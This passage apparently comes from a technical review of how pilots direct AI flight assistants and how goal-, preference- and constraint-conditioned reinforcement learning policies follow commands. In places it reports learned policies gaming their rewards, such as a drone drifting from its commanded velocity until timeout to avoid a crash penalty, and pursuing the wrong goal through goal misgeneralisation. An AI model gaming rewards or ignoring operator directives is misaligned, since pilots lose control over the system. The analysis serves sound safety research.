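A criterion in a sum like this is weaker than a constraint. Suppose an airport loses three points for too little remaining fuel but gains two for its weather and two for its runway. It ends up one point ahead of an airport that just meets all three criteria. A pilot who types in a fuel minimum probably means that no airport below it is acceptable, so the system would have to remove such airports before adding up the scores. (It did at least highlight the missed criterion in red.)

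Some pilots used the editing function to negotiate. When the system did not recommend the airport they favoured, they relaxed criteria until it did, and took the result as confirmation. This is weak confirmation, because they had changed the criteria to get it. One pilot could not get the system to recommend their preferred airport and thought further about the decision, which seems a better use of the tool. Zhang and colleagues recorded only five cases of negotiation, although pilots may have negotiated at other times without saying so.

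*Optimizing Decision Making in Aviation* describes another prototype, in which the pilot names a broad goal for a reroute instead of specifying individual criteria. The goal might be passenger comfort, the airline's profit or sparing the crew's attention, and the assistant searches for a route that serves it. Six pilots evaluated three versions. Naming a goal is quick, but it leaves the designers to decide what "comfort" means and how much fuel to use for it.

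### An assistant that acts on a timer

The prototypes described so far waited for the pilot before acting. *Principles for 'intelligent assistant' systems in future flight deck design* (Saunders, Blundell and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of one that acted unless the pilot stopped it, which Billings would have called management by exception. Four professional pilots each flew a simulator alone, as if their colleague were incapacitated. When an engine overheated, the assistant began working through the shutdown checklist. A display counted down the seconds to each action, and in some scenarios a voice announced the steps or the throttle levers moved by themselves.

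Stopping the assistant switched it off completely, so the pilots could not veto one step and keep its help with the rest. They also disagreed with its priorities. An aircraft that loses an engine in cruise usually has to descend, so they wanted to first set the thrust on the working engine and arrange the descent with air traffic control. The assistant left out the thrust step and carried on with the checklist.

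Watching the countdown took up attention that the pilots needed for flying. "You're expending a certain amount of your capacity to watch", one of them said. Another was unsure who was supposed to act when a timer ran out. In workshops before the trial, the pilots had suggested how long the steps should take, but they still found the pace too fast when they flew it. They asked for longer delays, or a button to start the assistant when they were ready.

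Saunders and colleagues based their findings on interviews with four pilots, which can't show how often such an assistant would cause mistakes. But the complaint about vetoes doesn't depend on the sample, because it follows from the design. If refusing one action means losing all the others, pilots will sometimes accept an action they would otherwise have refused.

### A language model in the cockpit

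*AdaptiveCoPilot* (Wen, Wu and colleagues, 2025) tested a system that uses a real language model. The pilot wears a sensor that measures blood oxygen in the front of the brain. Trained classifiers use the signal to label the pilot's working memory, attention and perception as underloaded, overloaded or about right. Microsoft's Phi-3 model then chooses whether to present the next checklist step as text, as speech, or as a virtual hand pointing at the right switch.

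Eight pilots did a helicopter's preflight checks in virtual reality with an ordinary checklist, with guidance in a randomly chosen form, and with the adaptive guidance. The classifiers rated working memory as "about right" more often with the adaptive guidance, but pilots made about 36% fewer errors with the ordinary checklist than with the adaptive system. Completion times were shorter with the adaptive system, according to the abstract, but the difference was not statistically significant. Wen and colleagues suspect that the guidance made pilots complacent. The language model also repeatedly confused problems of attention with problems of perception.

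Interviews with 13 pilots, from novices to two Black Hawk veterans, gave a much more favourable picture of the system than the error counts. The veterans thought it could be useful in training, but that experienced pilots would not want it in routine operations. Pilots evidently can like an assistant that makes them less accurate, so preference ratings are weak evidence that a design works. Much of the favourable evidence from NASA's trials also comes from such ratings.

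AdaptiveCoPilot clearly used trained models, but pilots could not give it directives because it inferred their needs from their brain activity and behaviour. The assistants that took directives ran on conventional software. Layton's planner was an optimiser, programmers wrote the knowledge in NASA's teaming agent, Zhang's recommendations came from a hand-tuned scoring function, and the engine-shutdown assistant followed a script.

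We can therefore learn more from these trials about pilots than about learned systems. Zhang and colleagues argue that a score with so many criteria is about as hard for a pilot to understand as a neural network. If so, their findings on how pilots use advice may well apply to learned systems too. Findings on how the machine responds to a directive may not. An engineer can calculate how moving a slider changes a scoring function, but not how it would change a learned policy's behavior in situations that training did not cover.

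### Is it worth the extra work?

Pilots must learn, remember and monitor every new way to direct an assistant. In *Pilot Attitudes Toward AI in the Cockpit*, Zhang, Liu and Hußmann interviewed four experienced pilots, who worried about this more than about trust. They expected AI to help when everything went to plan but to become a burden when the plan changed, because they would have to dismiss suggestions that no longer fitted or type in information the system lacked. Human-factors researchers call this "clumsy automation", which saves work when there is little to do and adds work when there is a lot.

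The objection seems strongest for emergency functions. NASA's 13 plays were for abnormal events, which most crews rarely meet. Sarter and Woods had found that 737 pilots were weakest on the functions that seldom came up in ordinary flying. More options can also slow people down. Operators at NASA's ground station took longer to send revised flight plans when they had the teaming tools, even when they left the recommendation unchanged.

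On the other hand, planning without these tools also takes work. Two of Layton's sketchers made six attempts each at a route around the San Antonio storms. The effort of directing an assistant should be compared with the effort of solving the problem by hand, and a tool that finds a legal, fuel-efficient route in seconds can be quite annoying to use and still save work. Optional controls may also add little work if the default settings are sensible, since pilots can ignore them, as several did with NASA's sliders. Controls are burdensome when a pilot must use them correctly and quickly to stop the machine from doing something wrong.

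The work also grows with the number of aircraft. *Wisk, NASA Test Single Ground Operator for Three Autonomous Aircraft* (Ryan, July 2026) describes a simulation by NASA and Wisk, a company developing pilotless aircraft. One supervisor on the ground oversaw three aircraft on fixed routes in the San Francisco Bay Area and talked to air traffic controllers, both in routine flight and when something went wrong. The researchers measured response times, delays, workload and situational awareness, but Ryan gives no results and does not say whether the aircraft's software was learned.

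In an earlier NASA experiment, when a captain in trouble asked the ground operator for help, the operator concentrated on that aircraft and stopped rerouting the others. Battiste and colleagues concluded that an operator who is helping one aircraft through an emergency should hand the rest to somebody else. On that advice, a supervisor with three aircraft would need a colleague who could take over two of them at short notice and who knew which directives were still in force on each.

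## Can a learned policy accept a new goal or preference in mid-flight?

In these trials, programmers decided what each slider and limit did, but a learned policy has to learn this in training. Researchers usually give the policy an extra input, which can be a goal, such as a heading or an altitude, or a set of weights for how much time, fuel and comfort matter. The pilot can then change this input during the flight without retraining the policy. Whether the aircraft follows the change depends largely on what training covered. Most of the evidence so far comes from simulators and small drones.

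### Making the goal an input

A goal-conditioned policy takes the current goal as an input, much as a policy could take the captain's altitude floor. Researchers write it π(*a* | *s*, *g*), the probability of taking action *a* in situation *s* when the goal is *g*. The reward now depends on the goal too. It might be the gap between the commanded and actual altitude, with a minus sign in front. Trainers draw many goals from a chosen range and adjust the network to maximise

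E[*r*(*s*₀, *g*) + γ*r*(*s*₁, *g*) + γ²*r*(*s*₂, *g*) + …],

where the average runs over goals as well as situations. A policy can therefore score well and still do badly on goals that seldom come up.

*MuJoCo-Drones-Gym* (2026), a drone simulator, includes a simple task in which a policy learns to follow a target velocity. At the start of each practice flight, the simulator draws a target between −0.5 and 0.5 metres per second along each axis. The policy receives this target alongside the drone's position, attitude and speed, and loses reward in proportion to the gap between target and actual velocity. A command of 2 metres per second along one axis would be four times the training maximum.

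*Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2020) traces the idea of training one agent for many goals to Kaelbling's work in 1993. In 2011, Horde learned a separate value function for each goal. A value function predicts the total future reward, which helps the training algorithm judge how good an action was. In 2015, Schaul and colleagues replaced the separate functions with a universal value function, *Q*(*s*, *a*, *g*), which takes the goal *g* as an input along with the state *s* and action *a*. With separate functions, an aircraft that has learned to reach 8,000 feet has no estimate for 8,100 feet. A universal function provides one, though it isn't guaranteed to be right. *Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (2025) describes a common design that encodes the state and the goal separately, then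 combines them. The two encoders can share a structure when the goal and the controlled variable are the same kind of quantity, such as a target altitude and the current altitude.

Early in training, the policy almost never reaches its goal, so it gets little indication of which actions were useful. *Hindsight Experience Replay* (2017) introduced a way to learn from these failures:

1. The program draws a goal, such as a heading of 090, and the policy flies an episode.
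2. The aircraft ends up on 070, so the episode counts as a failure.
3. The program saves a second copy of the episode with 070 written in as the goal, and recalculates the rewards. This copy is a success.
4. The training algorithm learns from both copies.

The policy learns how to reach heading 070 from an attempt at 090 that ended at 070, and the universal value function generalizes some of this to nearby headings. But the method can only relabel an episode with goals that the aircraft reached. If random flying never produces a steep climbing turn, relabelling won't supply an example of one.

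### How well do learned policies track flight commands?

*VVC-Gym* (Gong, Feng and colleagues, 2025) compared ways to train a policy to fly a simulated fixed-wing drone at a commanded speed, climb angle and heading. In the hard version of the task, climb angles ranged from -85 to 85 degrees and headings from -170 to 170 degrees. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm reached about 1% of the goals, and adding hindsight relabelling raised this to 8%. When the policy first learned to imitate flights by a simple hand-written controller and then trained with reinforcement learning, it reached 38%. With a larger set of better demonstrations, it reached 72%.

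The best learned policy was much more capable than the hand-written controller, which reached only 20% of the goals. But an airline pilot wouldn't ask for most of these manoeuvres, and a carefully tuned autopilot would be a tougher comparison.

On an easier version of the task, with climb angles within 10 degrees and headings within 30, one learned policy reached 90% of the goals when it used a conventional control law. The policy requested a roll rate and a load factor (how hard the aircraft pulls), and the control law converted these into elevator and aileron movements. When the policy moved the control surfaces directly, it reached 8% of the goals. This is encouraging for anyone who wants to keep an existing autopilot and add a learned assistant to it.

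Reaching a commanded value is also easier than holding it. Gong, Feng and colleagues trained policies under different definitions of success. Policies succeeded 84% of the time when the aircraft had to match the command for a single time step, but 22% of the time when it had to stay there for 30 steps, or three seconds, which is less time than a pilot expects an aircraft to hold a selected heading.

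Holding an altitude is a narrower task, and some learned policies do it well. In *FALCON-S*, El Hariry, Lima and colleagues (2026) simulated two small aircraft: a remote-controlled electric plane and the Airship V7, a prototype designed to fly close to the ground. Each flight began 12 to 18 metres above or below a commanded altitude between 20 and 100 metres. Policies trained with PPO, a reinforcement-learning algorithm, reached the altitude and held it to within a metre on every flight. Their error after settling was about 29 centimetres on the V7 and under 5 centimetres on the electric plane.

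SAC, another popular algorithm, was much less consistent. On the V7, its policies kept the aircraft flying in 83% of runs but reached and held the commanded altitude in only 50%, so in a third of runs the aircraft stayed in the air without following the command. Results also varied widely between three training runs that differed only in their random seed, so an engineer who tested only one could have concluded that SAC was better or worse than PPO.

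Where it worked, a conventional controller was far more precise than any learned policy, with an error below a thousandth of a millimetre on the V7. On the electric plane, it reached the target altitude in only half the runs, while the learned policies nearly always did.

El Hariry and colleagues also trained policies to follow continuous commands for bank angle, climb rate and airspeed. Policies trained with PPO kept the average bank error between 0.4 and 2.3 degrees across four manoeuvres on each aircraft, although one left the safe flight envelope on the V7. These flights had still air, perfect sensors and no delay. Adding sensor noise made almost no difference, but an 80-millisecond sensor delay raised the V7's bank error from 2 to about 21 degrees. In the strongest turbulence, the electric plane left its flight envelope on all four manoeuvres.

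Learned policies have also flown real drones. In *RAPTOR* (2025), a single policy followed set paths on ten different quadrotors, flying indoors at up to 3 or 4 metres per second. On a figure-of-eight, its error was slightly larger than the 17 centimetres achieved by a policy trained for one specific drone. *Quadrotor Navigation using Reinforcement Learning with Privileged Information* (2025) reports 20 outdoor flights without a crash, in a test arena and among trees, covering 589 metres in total.

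### Changing the command during the flight

In the standard setup described in *Hindsight Experience Replay*, the goal stays fixed for the whole episode. A policy trained this way can still accept a new goal partway through. If it has no memory, its action depends only on the current situation and goal, so changing the goal in mid-flight is equivalent to starting a new episode from wherever the aircraft is.

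That starting point may be rare or missing in the training data. If every training episode began in level flight, few may have included a steep left turn with the goal on the right. A policy without memory also has no record of what the pilot asked for a minute ago. Any constraint that should still apply after the goal changes has to remain among the inputs, or the policy will stop following it.

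There is some direct evidence that a learned policy can accept a new goal in mid-flight. El Hariry and colleagues gave their PPO policies a sequence of altitudes within one flight, and after each change the altitude error fell back to within a metre and stayed there. Gong, Feng and colleagues gave a policy three goals in turn, a level turn, an acceleration and a climb, and it completed the whole manoeuvre.

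El Hariry and colleagues gave each new altitude only after the aircraft had settled at the previous one. Air traffic controllers may assign a new altitude halfway through a climb, or just as the aircraft is levelling off, a point at which conventional autopilots have surprised pilots. Testing this in a simulator would take little effort, and developers could prepare the policy for it by choosing a new goal at random moments in each training episode.

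Sometimes the aircraft can't satisfy all its commands at once. When El Hariry and colleagues commanded a 45-degree bank, the V7 held the bank but fell short of its commanded climb rate, while the electric plane kept climbing but lost airspeed. Training had fixed these priorities, and the pilot had no input for changing them.

### Giving the policy weights

A preference-conditioned policy takes such priorities as an input. Trainers keep a separate reward for each objective, such as time, fuel and comfort, and the pilot supplies weights *w* that add up to 1. The policy should then maximise *w*·*v*, a weighted sum like the score for diversion airports, except that each component of *v* is the expected total reward for one objective. Trainers typically draw new weights for each episode, so that one policy learns to serve many preferences. Designers have to put the objectives on comparable scales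 first, because if the rewards count fuel in kilograms and time in hours, equal weights will make the policy optimise almost entirely for fuel.

de las Heras Molins, Yalcinkaya and colleagues (2026), in *Controllability in preference-conditioned multi-objective reinforcement learning*, asked whether changing the weights reliably changes behaviour. They trained agents on three video games and found that standard measures of performance couldn't answer the question. One common measure, hypervolume, rewards an agent for producing good and varied outcomes. In two of the three games, an agent that never received the weights scored higher on it than the agent that used them.

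As a more direct test, they proposed running the agent with 30 different weight settings, ranking the runs by the weight on one objective, and checking whether the reward for that objective follows the same order. A score of 1 means the two rankings match, 0 means they are unrelated, and −1 means they are reversed.

In Tetris, the three objectives scored between 0.70 and 0.87, so the weights worked fairly well. In Snake, the weight on avoiding death scored 0.96, but the weight on eating the remains of other snakes scored −0.66, so raising it tended to reduce that behavior. A comfort slider with the same fault would make the ride rougher when the captain turned it up, and an average over all the sliders might hide the problem.

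de las Heras Molins and colleagues also changed the weights halfway through a one-minute game of Tetris, from dropping pieces quickly and making combinations to rotating pieces as much as possible. The agent soon began rotating them more often. There was a short lag, which they attributed to a layer of the network that carries information over from earlier moments. This was a single illustrative game, but a similar lag in an aircraft would need measuring, since a policy with memory doesn't treat a new preference as a completely fresh start.

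### The balanced option that no weights select

Even a policy that responds perfectly to its weights may never choose an option the pilot wants. Suppose an assistant chooses among three routes, each scored for time saved and comfort. The fast route scores (10, 0), the smooth route (0, 10) and the balanced route (4, 4). The table shows the weighted totals for three settings, with the weight on time listed first.

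| Route | Weights 0.6, 0.4 | Weights 0.5, 0.5 | Weights 0.4, 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast (10, 0) | 6 | 5 | 4 |
| Smooth (0, 10) | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| Balanced (4, 4) | 4 | 4 | 4 |

The balanced route scores 4 at every setting. If the weight on time is *w*, the fast route scores 10*w* and the smooth route scores 10(1 − *w*), and the larger of these is always at least 5. So no setting selects the balanced route, although neither of the other routes beats it on both objectives. A captain who wants a compromise and moves the slider around the middle will see the assistant switch between the fast and smooth routes. If the balanced route had scored 6 on both objectives, any weight on time between 0.4 and 0.6 would have selected it.

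Researchers disagree about whether this is a real limitation. *Pareto Conditioned Networks* (2022) argues that methods based on linear weights cannot find such options, and *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* (2024) gives an example where they miss some of the best choices. *A Reward-Free Viewpoint on Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026), however, argues that linear weights can reach every outcome worth having.

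The disagreement is about whether the policy may choose at random. If the assistant chooses between the fast and smooth routes at random with equal probability, its average score is (5, 5), which beats the balanced route's (4, 4) on both objectives. But on any one flight, a captain who asked for balance gets either a fast, rough flight or a slow, smooth one, and would reasonably conclude that the assistant had ignored the request. For directing a single flight, the limitation therefore seems real to me only when the routes cannot be blended, as when the aircraft must pass a storm on one side or the other.

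The flaw still matters in practice. *Preference Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that many recent methods rely on linear weighting, even when described differently. One remedy is Tchebycheff weighting, which measures how far each option falls short of the best score available on each objective, here (10, 10), and picks the option whose largest weighted shortfall is smallest. With equal weights, the fast and smooth routes each have a largest shortfall of 0.5 × 10 = 5, while the balanced route has 0.5 × 6 = 3 and is chosen. The same route is chosen for any weight on time between 0.375 and 0.625.

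*A Single Deep Preference-Conditioned Policy for Learning Pareto Coverage Sets* (Kubo, Nakanishi and Ishii, 2026) studies a smoothed version of this rule and proves that, under mild conditions, each preference leads to exactly one best set of average returns, and a small change in preference changes those returns only slightly. That would rule out sudden jumps in the average outcome as the pilot moves a slider. The proof covers models with a finite list of situations, not a neural network flying an aircraft. It also concerns averages, so the coin toss remains a problem. The toss has an average shortfall of 5 on each objective, which gives a weighted shortfall of 2.5 and would beat the balanced route. A designer who wants a balanced flight every time has to score individual flights or forbid the policy from choosing at random.

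*Pareto Conditioned Networks* gives the policy a target outcome instead of weights. The captain could ask for (4, 4) directly, perhaps as an arrival time and a level of turbulence. This is probably closer to how pilots think, but the captain can now also ask for (9, 9), which no route provides. The policy's response to an impossible request is hard to predict.

*A Distributional View on Multi-Objective Policy Optimization* (2020) limits how much each objective can influence the policy during training. Repeating the training with different limits produces a set of policies. In flight, the pilot could choose one of these policies but could not ask for one between them.

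### Three ways to miss a directive

Conditioning a learned policy on a goal or preference gives the pilot a way to change either in flight, but it doesn't guarantee that the policy will follow the new input. When the aircraft does something other than what the pilot asked, the cause matters because each kind of failure needs a different test and repair.

**The policy ignores the goal input.** This can happen when something else in training predicted the reward equally well. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025), agents trained in mazes where the cheese usually lay in a corner. When it lay elsewhere, most of the agents that did badly still headed for the corner. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls such competent pursuit of the wrong goal "goal misgeneralisation". If an aircraft's policy was trained with low target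 altitudes always paired with low target speeds, it might descend in response to the speed command and ignore the altitude command. Engineers can look for this by changing one input at a time and checking that the right part of the behaviour changes. They can prevent much of it by varying the inputs independently in training.

Some designs also give the input a larger role inside the network. *User-Conditioned Neural Control Policies for Mobile Robotics* (2022) fed a user's setting into a drone-racing policy through layers that rescale the network's internal values. *Hyper-GoalNet* (2025), a system for robot arms, goes further by generating the policy's weights from the goal.

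**The policy can fail on an unfamiliar goal.** *Hyper-GoalNet* acknowledges that goals outside its training data can produce erratic policies. *Improving the Continuity of Goal-Achievement Ability via Policy Self-Regularization* (Gong, Yang and colleagues, 2025) found that policies for robot arms and a simulated fixed-wing aircraft could achieve one goal but fail at a neighbouring one. In its example, an aircraft that can turn right by 30 degrees may fail to turn by 30.1, even though the allowed error is 1 degree and repeating the 30-degree turn would be good enough. For goals close to one that the policy could achieve, success was typically below 60%.

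They penalise the policy during training when it behaves too differently for two neighbouring goals, which raised success on those goals well above 60%. The penalty allows small differences, because a policy that behaved identically for every goal would be ignoring the goal. The finding means that an engineer can't assume from successful tests at 30 and 31 degrees that the policy will also succeed in between.

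Another approach is to detect doubtful goals before acting on them. *Bilinear Flow Policy* (2026) improved success on unseen goals in five simulated robot-arm tasks and two real ones, and it also signals where its extrapolation is better supported. An assistant with a similar signal could warn the captain that a requested manoeuvre was outside its training. The signal might not work as well in flight, so it would need to be tested there.

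**The policy pursues the right goal by an unwanted route.** Suppose the captain changes the heading from 350 to 010. If the reward depends only on the final heading, a 340-degree turn to the left earns as much as a 20-degree turn to the right. Penalising delay makes the short turn earn more, but penalties can have side effects. Gong, Feng and colleagues gave their drone a large fixed penalty for crashing, rolling continuously or drifting steadily away from its goal. During one stage of training, the policy learned to move away from the commanded velocity until the episode timed out, because a timeout carried no such penalty. They largely avoided this by scaling the penalty to the time remaining in the episode.

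They also had to end episodes in which the drone kept rolling, because a commanded speed, climb angle and heading don't specify the bank angle. A goal that includes the bank angle, like the commands in *FALCON-S*, leaves less room for unexpected behavior. But it also gives the pilot more to specify, which makes the assistant somewhat more like a conventional autopilot with knobs to set.

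## Does training under a constraint make a policy keep to it every time?

A captain who sets an altitude floor wants the assistant to stay above it, even when flying lower would shorten the flight. A policy that weighs the floor against other objectives might go below it. Researchers therefore usually keep limits out of the reward and train the policy to keep violations within a set limit. But the most common version of this method limits only the average across many flights, so the policy can meet that limit and still go below the floor on the captain's flight.

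### Reward, cost and budget

The standard formulation is the constrained Markov decision process. An ordinary Markov decision process, the mathematical model behind most reinforcement learning, consists of situations, actions, rewards and the probabilities of what happens next. The constrained version adds a cost, which might be 1 for every second below the floor and 0 otherwise, and a budget *d*. Training then looks for the policy π that solves

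maximise *J*(π) subject to *C*(π) ≤ *d*,

where *J*(π) is the expected total reward and *C*(π) is the expected total cost. Both are averages over the training distribution.

Since costs are never negative, their average can meet a budget of zero only if violations have no chance of happening. *SB-TRPO* (2025) argues that a zero budget is right for serious hazards, because any positive budget permits some violations and makes somebody choose an arbitrary level of acceptable risk.

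Why not just subtract a penalty from the reward? Ray, Achiam and Amodei, in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, point out that designers cannot tell in advance which penalty will produce the safety they want. If it is too small, the policy learns to break the limit, and if it is too large, the policy may learn nothing useful. The Lagrange-multiplier method adjusts the penalty during training. It combines reward and cost into

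*J*(π) − λ(*C*(π) − *d*),

where λ, the multiplier, is the current price of a unit of cost. Training then repeats four steps:

1. The current policy flies a batch of simulated flights.
2. The training program compares the average cost of the batch with *d*.
3. If the average is above *d*, the program raises λ. If it is below, the program lowers λ, but never below zero.
4. The program adjusts the policy's weights to increase the reward minus λ times the cost.

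Ideally, λ settles at a value that keeps the average cost just within the budget. The program then freezes the policy and discards λ, so nothing aboard the aircraft is counting seconds below the floor. (The controller in *Action-Increment-Constrained Policy Optimization for Smooth Online Adaptive Critic Flight Control* (2025) is an exception. It keeps learning as it runs, and adjusts λ to limit how abruptly the control surfaces move.)

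In practice λ often fails to settle. *Learning When to Act* (2026) gave a Lagrangian learner a violation budget of 1% on a simulated quadrotor. The best version saved during training had a violation rate of 35%, and the final version 59%. *Comfort as a Constraint or as a Cost in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a different problem in heating a building. Some simulated runs began with the temperature already outside the comfort range, so no policy could bring the average violation to zero, and λ rose to its maximum in all ten training runs. A pilot could cause the same problem by setting a floor of 10,000 feet while the aircraft is at 9,500. Trainers would first have to decide what counts as obeying in that case, perhaps climbing promptly.

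Better ways of adjusting λ reduce violations during training. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) reports that policies learning three tasks with simulated wheeled robots exceeded their limits 47 to 90% of the time during training with the classical method, and 21 to 50% of the time with an improved one. Violations in a simulator hurt nobody, but a policy that breaks a limit for most of its training has had little practice in keeping it.

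### Constrained policy optimisation and Safety Gym

Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017) introduced an algorithm called CPO in *Constrained Policy Optimization*. It changes the policy in small steps, looking each time for the step that most increases the reward while keeping the predicted cost within the budget. They described it as the first general-purpose algorithm of its kind to guarantee "near-constraint satisfaction" at every update.

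The word "near" matters here. The guarantee is that the expected cost after an update is at most

*d* + √(2δ) γε / (1 − γ)²,

where δ limits how far the policy may move in one update, γ is the factor that makes later costs count for less, and ε is the largest expected change in cost that the new policy's actions cause in any one situation. With the typical values δ = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, the extra term is about 1,400 times ε. If each second below the floor costs 1, the discounted total can never exceed 100 anyway, so the bound tells an engineer something only when ε is below about 0.07. It is also a bound on an average.

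OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019) gave researchers a common set of tests in which simulated robots had to reach goals, press buttons or push boxes while avoiding hazards. In their experiments, Ray and colleagues set a limit of 25 unsafe steps per 1,000-step episode. CPO exceeded the limit on nearly all of the 18 constrained tasks, while the two Lagrangian methods mostly met it. The Lagrangian methods gave up reward to do this, with one earning on average about a quarter as much as PPO without constraints and the other about a third.

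An agent that meets this budget may still spend 2.5% of its time doing something unsafe. On a 1,000-second flight, that would be 25 seconds below the captain's floor. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) therefore recommends Lagrangian methods for limits on expected cost and warns against confusing them with a hard safety filter.

### A 5% limit in two contexts

Bagci, Yalcindag and colleagues (2026), in *Constraint-Aware Decision Support for Tactical Air Mission Planning*, use a small example to explain what an average can hide. A planner tolerates violations in at most 5% of decisions, and faces two equally likely contexts, A and B. Three options are available in both:

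- A risky plan earns a reward of 1.0 and breaks a limit 60% of the time.
- A cautious plan earns 0.8. It never breaks a limit in A, but does so 10% of the time in B.
- Deferring the decision earns 0.3 and breaks nothing.

The best choice depends on how the planner reads "at most 5%".

| Reading of the limit | Choice in A | Choice in B | Mean reward | Average violations | Violations in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
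| Ignore it | Risky | Risky | 1.00 | 60% | 60% |
| 5% on average | Cautious | Cautious | 0.80 | 5% | 10% |
| 5% for the plan chosen in each context | Cautious | Defer | 0.55 | 0% | 0% |

The cautious plan meets the average limit exactly, because rates of 0% in A and 10% in B average 5%. But anyone in B still faces the 10% rate. If A is a clear day and B a stormy one, the captain can see which it is and wants a limit that holds in that weather.

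An intermediate reading requires the violation rate to stay within 5% over many decisions in each context. A policy could then toss a coin in B between the cautious plan and deferring, which gives a violation rate of 5% there and a mean reward of 0.675. This has the same drawback as tossing a coin between a fast route and a smooth one, since each flight that uses the cautious plan still has a 10% risk of a violation.

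### The same problem in a wargame

Bagci and colleagues then compared seven learning methods in Command: Modern Operations, a wargame simulator. Each policy made one decision per mission, choosing a complete air strike plan from 8,640 combinations of routes, timing, weapons and other settings. A script then flew the plan. A mission counted as a violation if fewer than 90% of the crewed aircraft survived, if a surviving aircraft returned with less than 15% of its fuel, or if a crewed aircraft entered closed airspace.

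Bagci and colleagues trained each method three times with different random seeds, for 8,000 missions each time, and tested every resulting policy on 200 new variations of each of five scenarios. None of the policies steered an aircraft from moment to moment, so their violation rates are weak evidence about a learned autopilot. A 5% limit would also be far too lax for an airliner. But in either setting, the average violation rate can be low even when the rate in one scenario is high.

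The unconstrained policies broke a limit in 44% of their test missions. Three-quarters of these violations were entries into closed airspace, which the reward did not cover.

Limiting a policy's average violation rate doesn't guarantee a low rate in every scenario. Four of the methods limited the average and learned to do the task. Their recommended plans had a measured violation rate of 5% or less in 56 of the 60 combinations of method, scenario and seed. One exception came from a Lagrangian policy that violated limits in 3.9% of its missions overall, within the 5% allowed. All of its violations were in one scenario, where the rate was 19.5%. One of the CPO policies had a rate of 3.4% overall and 17% in its worst scenario.

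Bagci and colleagues' own method, HardNet-PPO, restricts the policy to a "certified set" of plans, which always includes standing down. Five classifiers estimate the risk of each other plan, and the plan enters the set only if the highest estimate is 5% or below. The program checks these estimates on the final quarter of the training missions and tightens the threshold where they are too low.

These policies stayed within 5% in every scenario and for every seed, and the worst measured rate was 3%. Two of the average-constrained methods also did so for the single plan that each policy recommended. But when Bagci and colleagues drew plans at random from each policy, as a tool might do to offer alternatives, HardNet-PPO broke limits in 19 of 3,000 missions, and those two methods broke them in 87 and 174.

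"Certified" here means that a plan passed a learned screen, which can be wrong. For closed airspace, the program could instead calculate from the map whether the strike aircraft's planned route crossed a closed area, and remove any route that did before the policy chose. None of the test missions flown by the two methods with this check entered closed airspace. Many of a captain's limits can be checked the same way, at least when the assistant is proposing a route, and there is no reason to leave them to training.

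### Fifty-nine trials without a failure

The planner in the two-context example knows how risky each plan is, but a learner has to find out by trying. If a plan violates a limit 5% of the time, the chance of *n* trials in a row without a violation is 0.95ⁿ, which is 5.1% for 58 trials and 4.8% for 59. So it takes at least 59 trials without a violation to show, with 95% confidence, that the rate is no higher than 5%. For smaller rates, the number of trials needed is roughly 3 divided by the rate, so showing that a policy violates the limit on no more than one flight in a million takes about 3 million flights without a violation.

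A cautious learner may never collect the 59 trials. While HardNet-PPO was exploring, each violation stopped it from trying plans outside the certified set in that scenario for about 20 missions. In one scenario, two of its three training runs attacked only 58 and 64 times during exploration, and 55 and 54 of these missions broke a limit. Both policies ended up standing down every time, although a safe and effective plan existed. The third run found it, and so did two of the unconstrained runs, after a period in which roughly two-thirds of their missions there broke a limit.

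A policy that always stands down never violates a constraint, so nobody can tell from the violation rate alone whether it correctly found every plan too dangerous or failed to find a good one. Bagci and colleagues therefore want the deferral rate and the effect of the mission reported as well. The deferral rate can also mislead. In one scenario, a HardNet-PPO policy went ahead in all 200 tests and broke no limits, but it destroyed no targets.

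A diversion assistant that rejected every airport would look equally safe. Deferring is harder for a controller, because an aircraft in flight can't stop and wait. The nearest equivalent is handing control back to the captain. A controller that did this whenever the aircraft approached a limit would avoid violations itself by leaving the captain to fly the hardest parts of the flight.

### Limiting the chance, the tail or every flight

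Researchers have several alternatives to a limit on the average. Suppose an assistant makes 100 simulated flights with the same altitude floor. It stays above the floor on 95 and spends 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100 seconds below it on the other five. The average is 3 seconds per flight, which could suggest that the assistant only ever dips below the floor briefly.

A chance constraint limits the probability of a violation, which is 5% here. It counts 20 seconds below the floor the same as 100, unless the designer defines a violation by its length. In *Distribution-Agnostic Robust Trajectory Optimization via Chance-Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the training program sorts simulated runs from best to worst to estimate whether a policy meets such a limit. With a limit of 5%, the run 95% of the way down the list must still be acceptable. *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional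 Certificates* (2026) adds a final check on fresh runs. The check accepts the policy only if the upper end of the confidence interval for the violation probability is within the limit, and otherwise returns "unresolved". That seems more accurate than a pass or a fail when there is little evidence.

A tail-risk limit applies to the average over the worst cases, usually called the conditional value at risk. For the worst 5% of these flights, that average is 60 seconds, so a limit of 10 seconds would reject an assistant that looked fine on average across all flights. But such a limit still permits some violations.

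Almost-sure methods aim for a limit that holds on every flight, except in cases with zero probability. Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022), in *Sauté RL*, do this by letting the policy see how much of its budget is left. In the simplest form, the remaining budget *z* starts at *d* and falls by the cost of each step:

*z*ₜ₊₁ = *z*ₜ − *c*ₜ.

The policy takes the remaining budget, *z*, as an input alongside the situation, so it can act more carefully as the budget runs down. If *z* falls below zero, the penalty is infinite in the theory and large in practice. *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (2021) also tracks a remaining budget, counted in units of damage.

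Sootla and colleagues showed that a policy can meet a limit on average without meeting it on every run, even when only the starting position is random. In a double-pendulum task, policies trained with CPO and a Lagrangian method met the average limit by favouring safety from some starting positions and performance from others. In a simpler single-pendulum task, budget tracking kept every test run within the limit with three learning algorithms, but in a more complicated Safety Gym task, a few runs still broke it. The theorem applies to an optimal policy under an infinite penalty, which a trained network only approximates. Raising the penalty doesn't necessarily help, since very large values made training numerically unstable and produced more violations.

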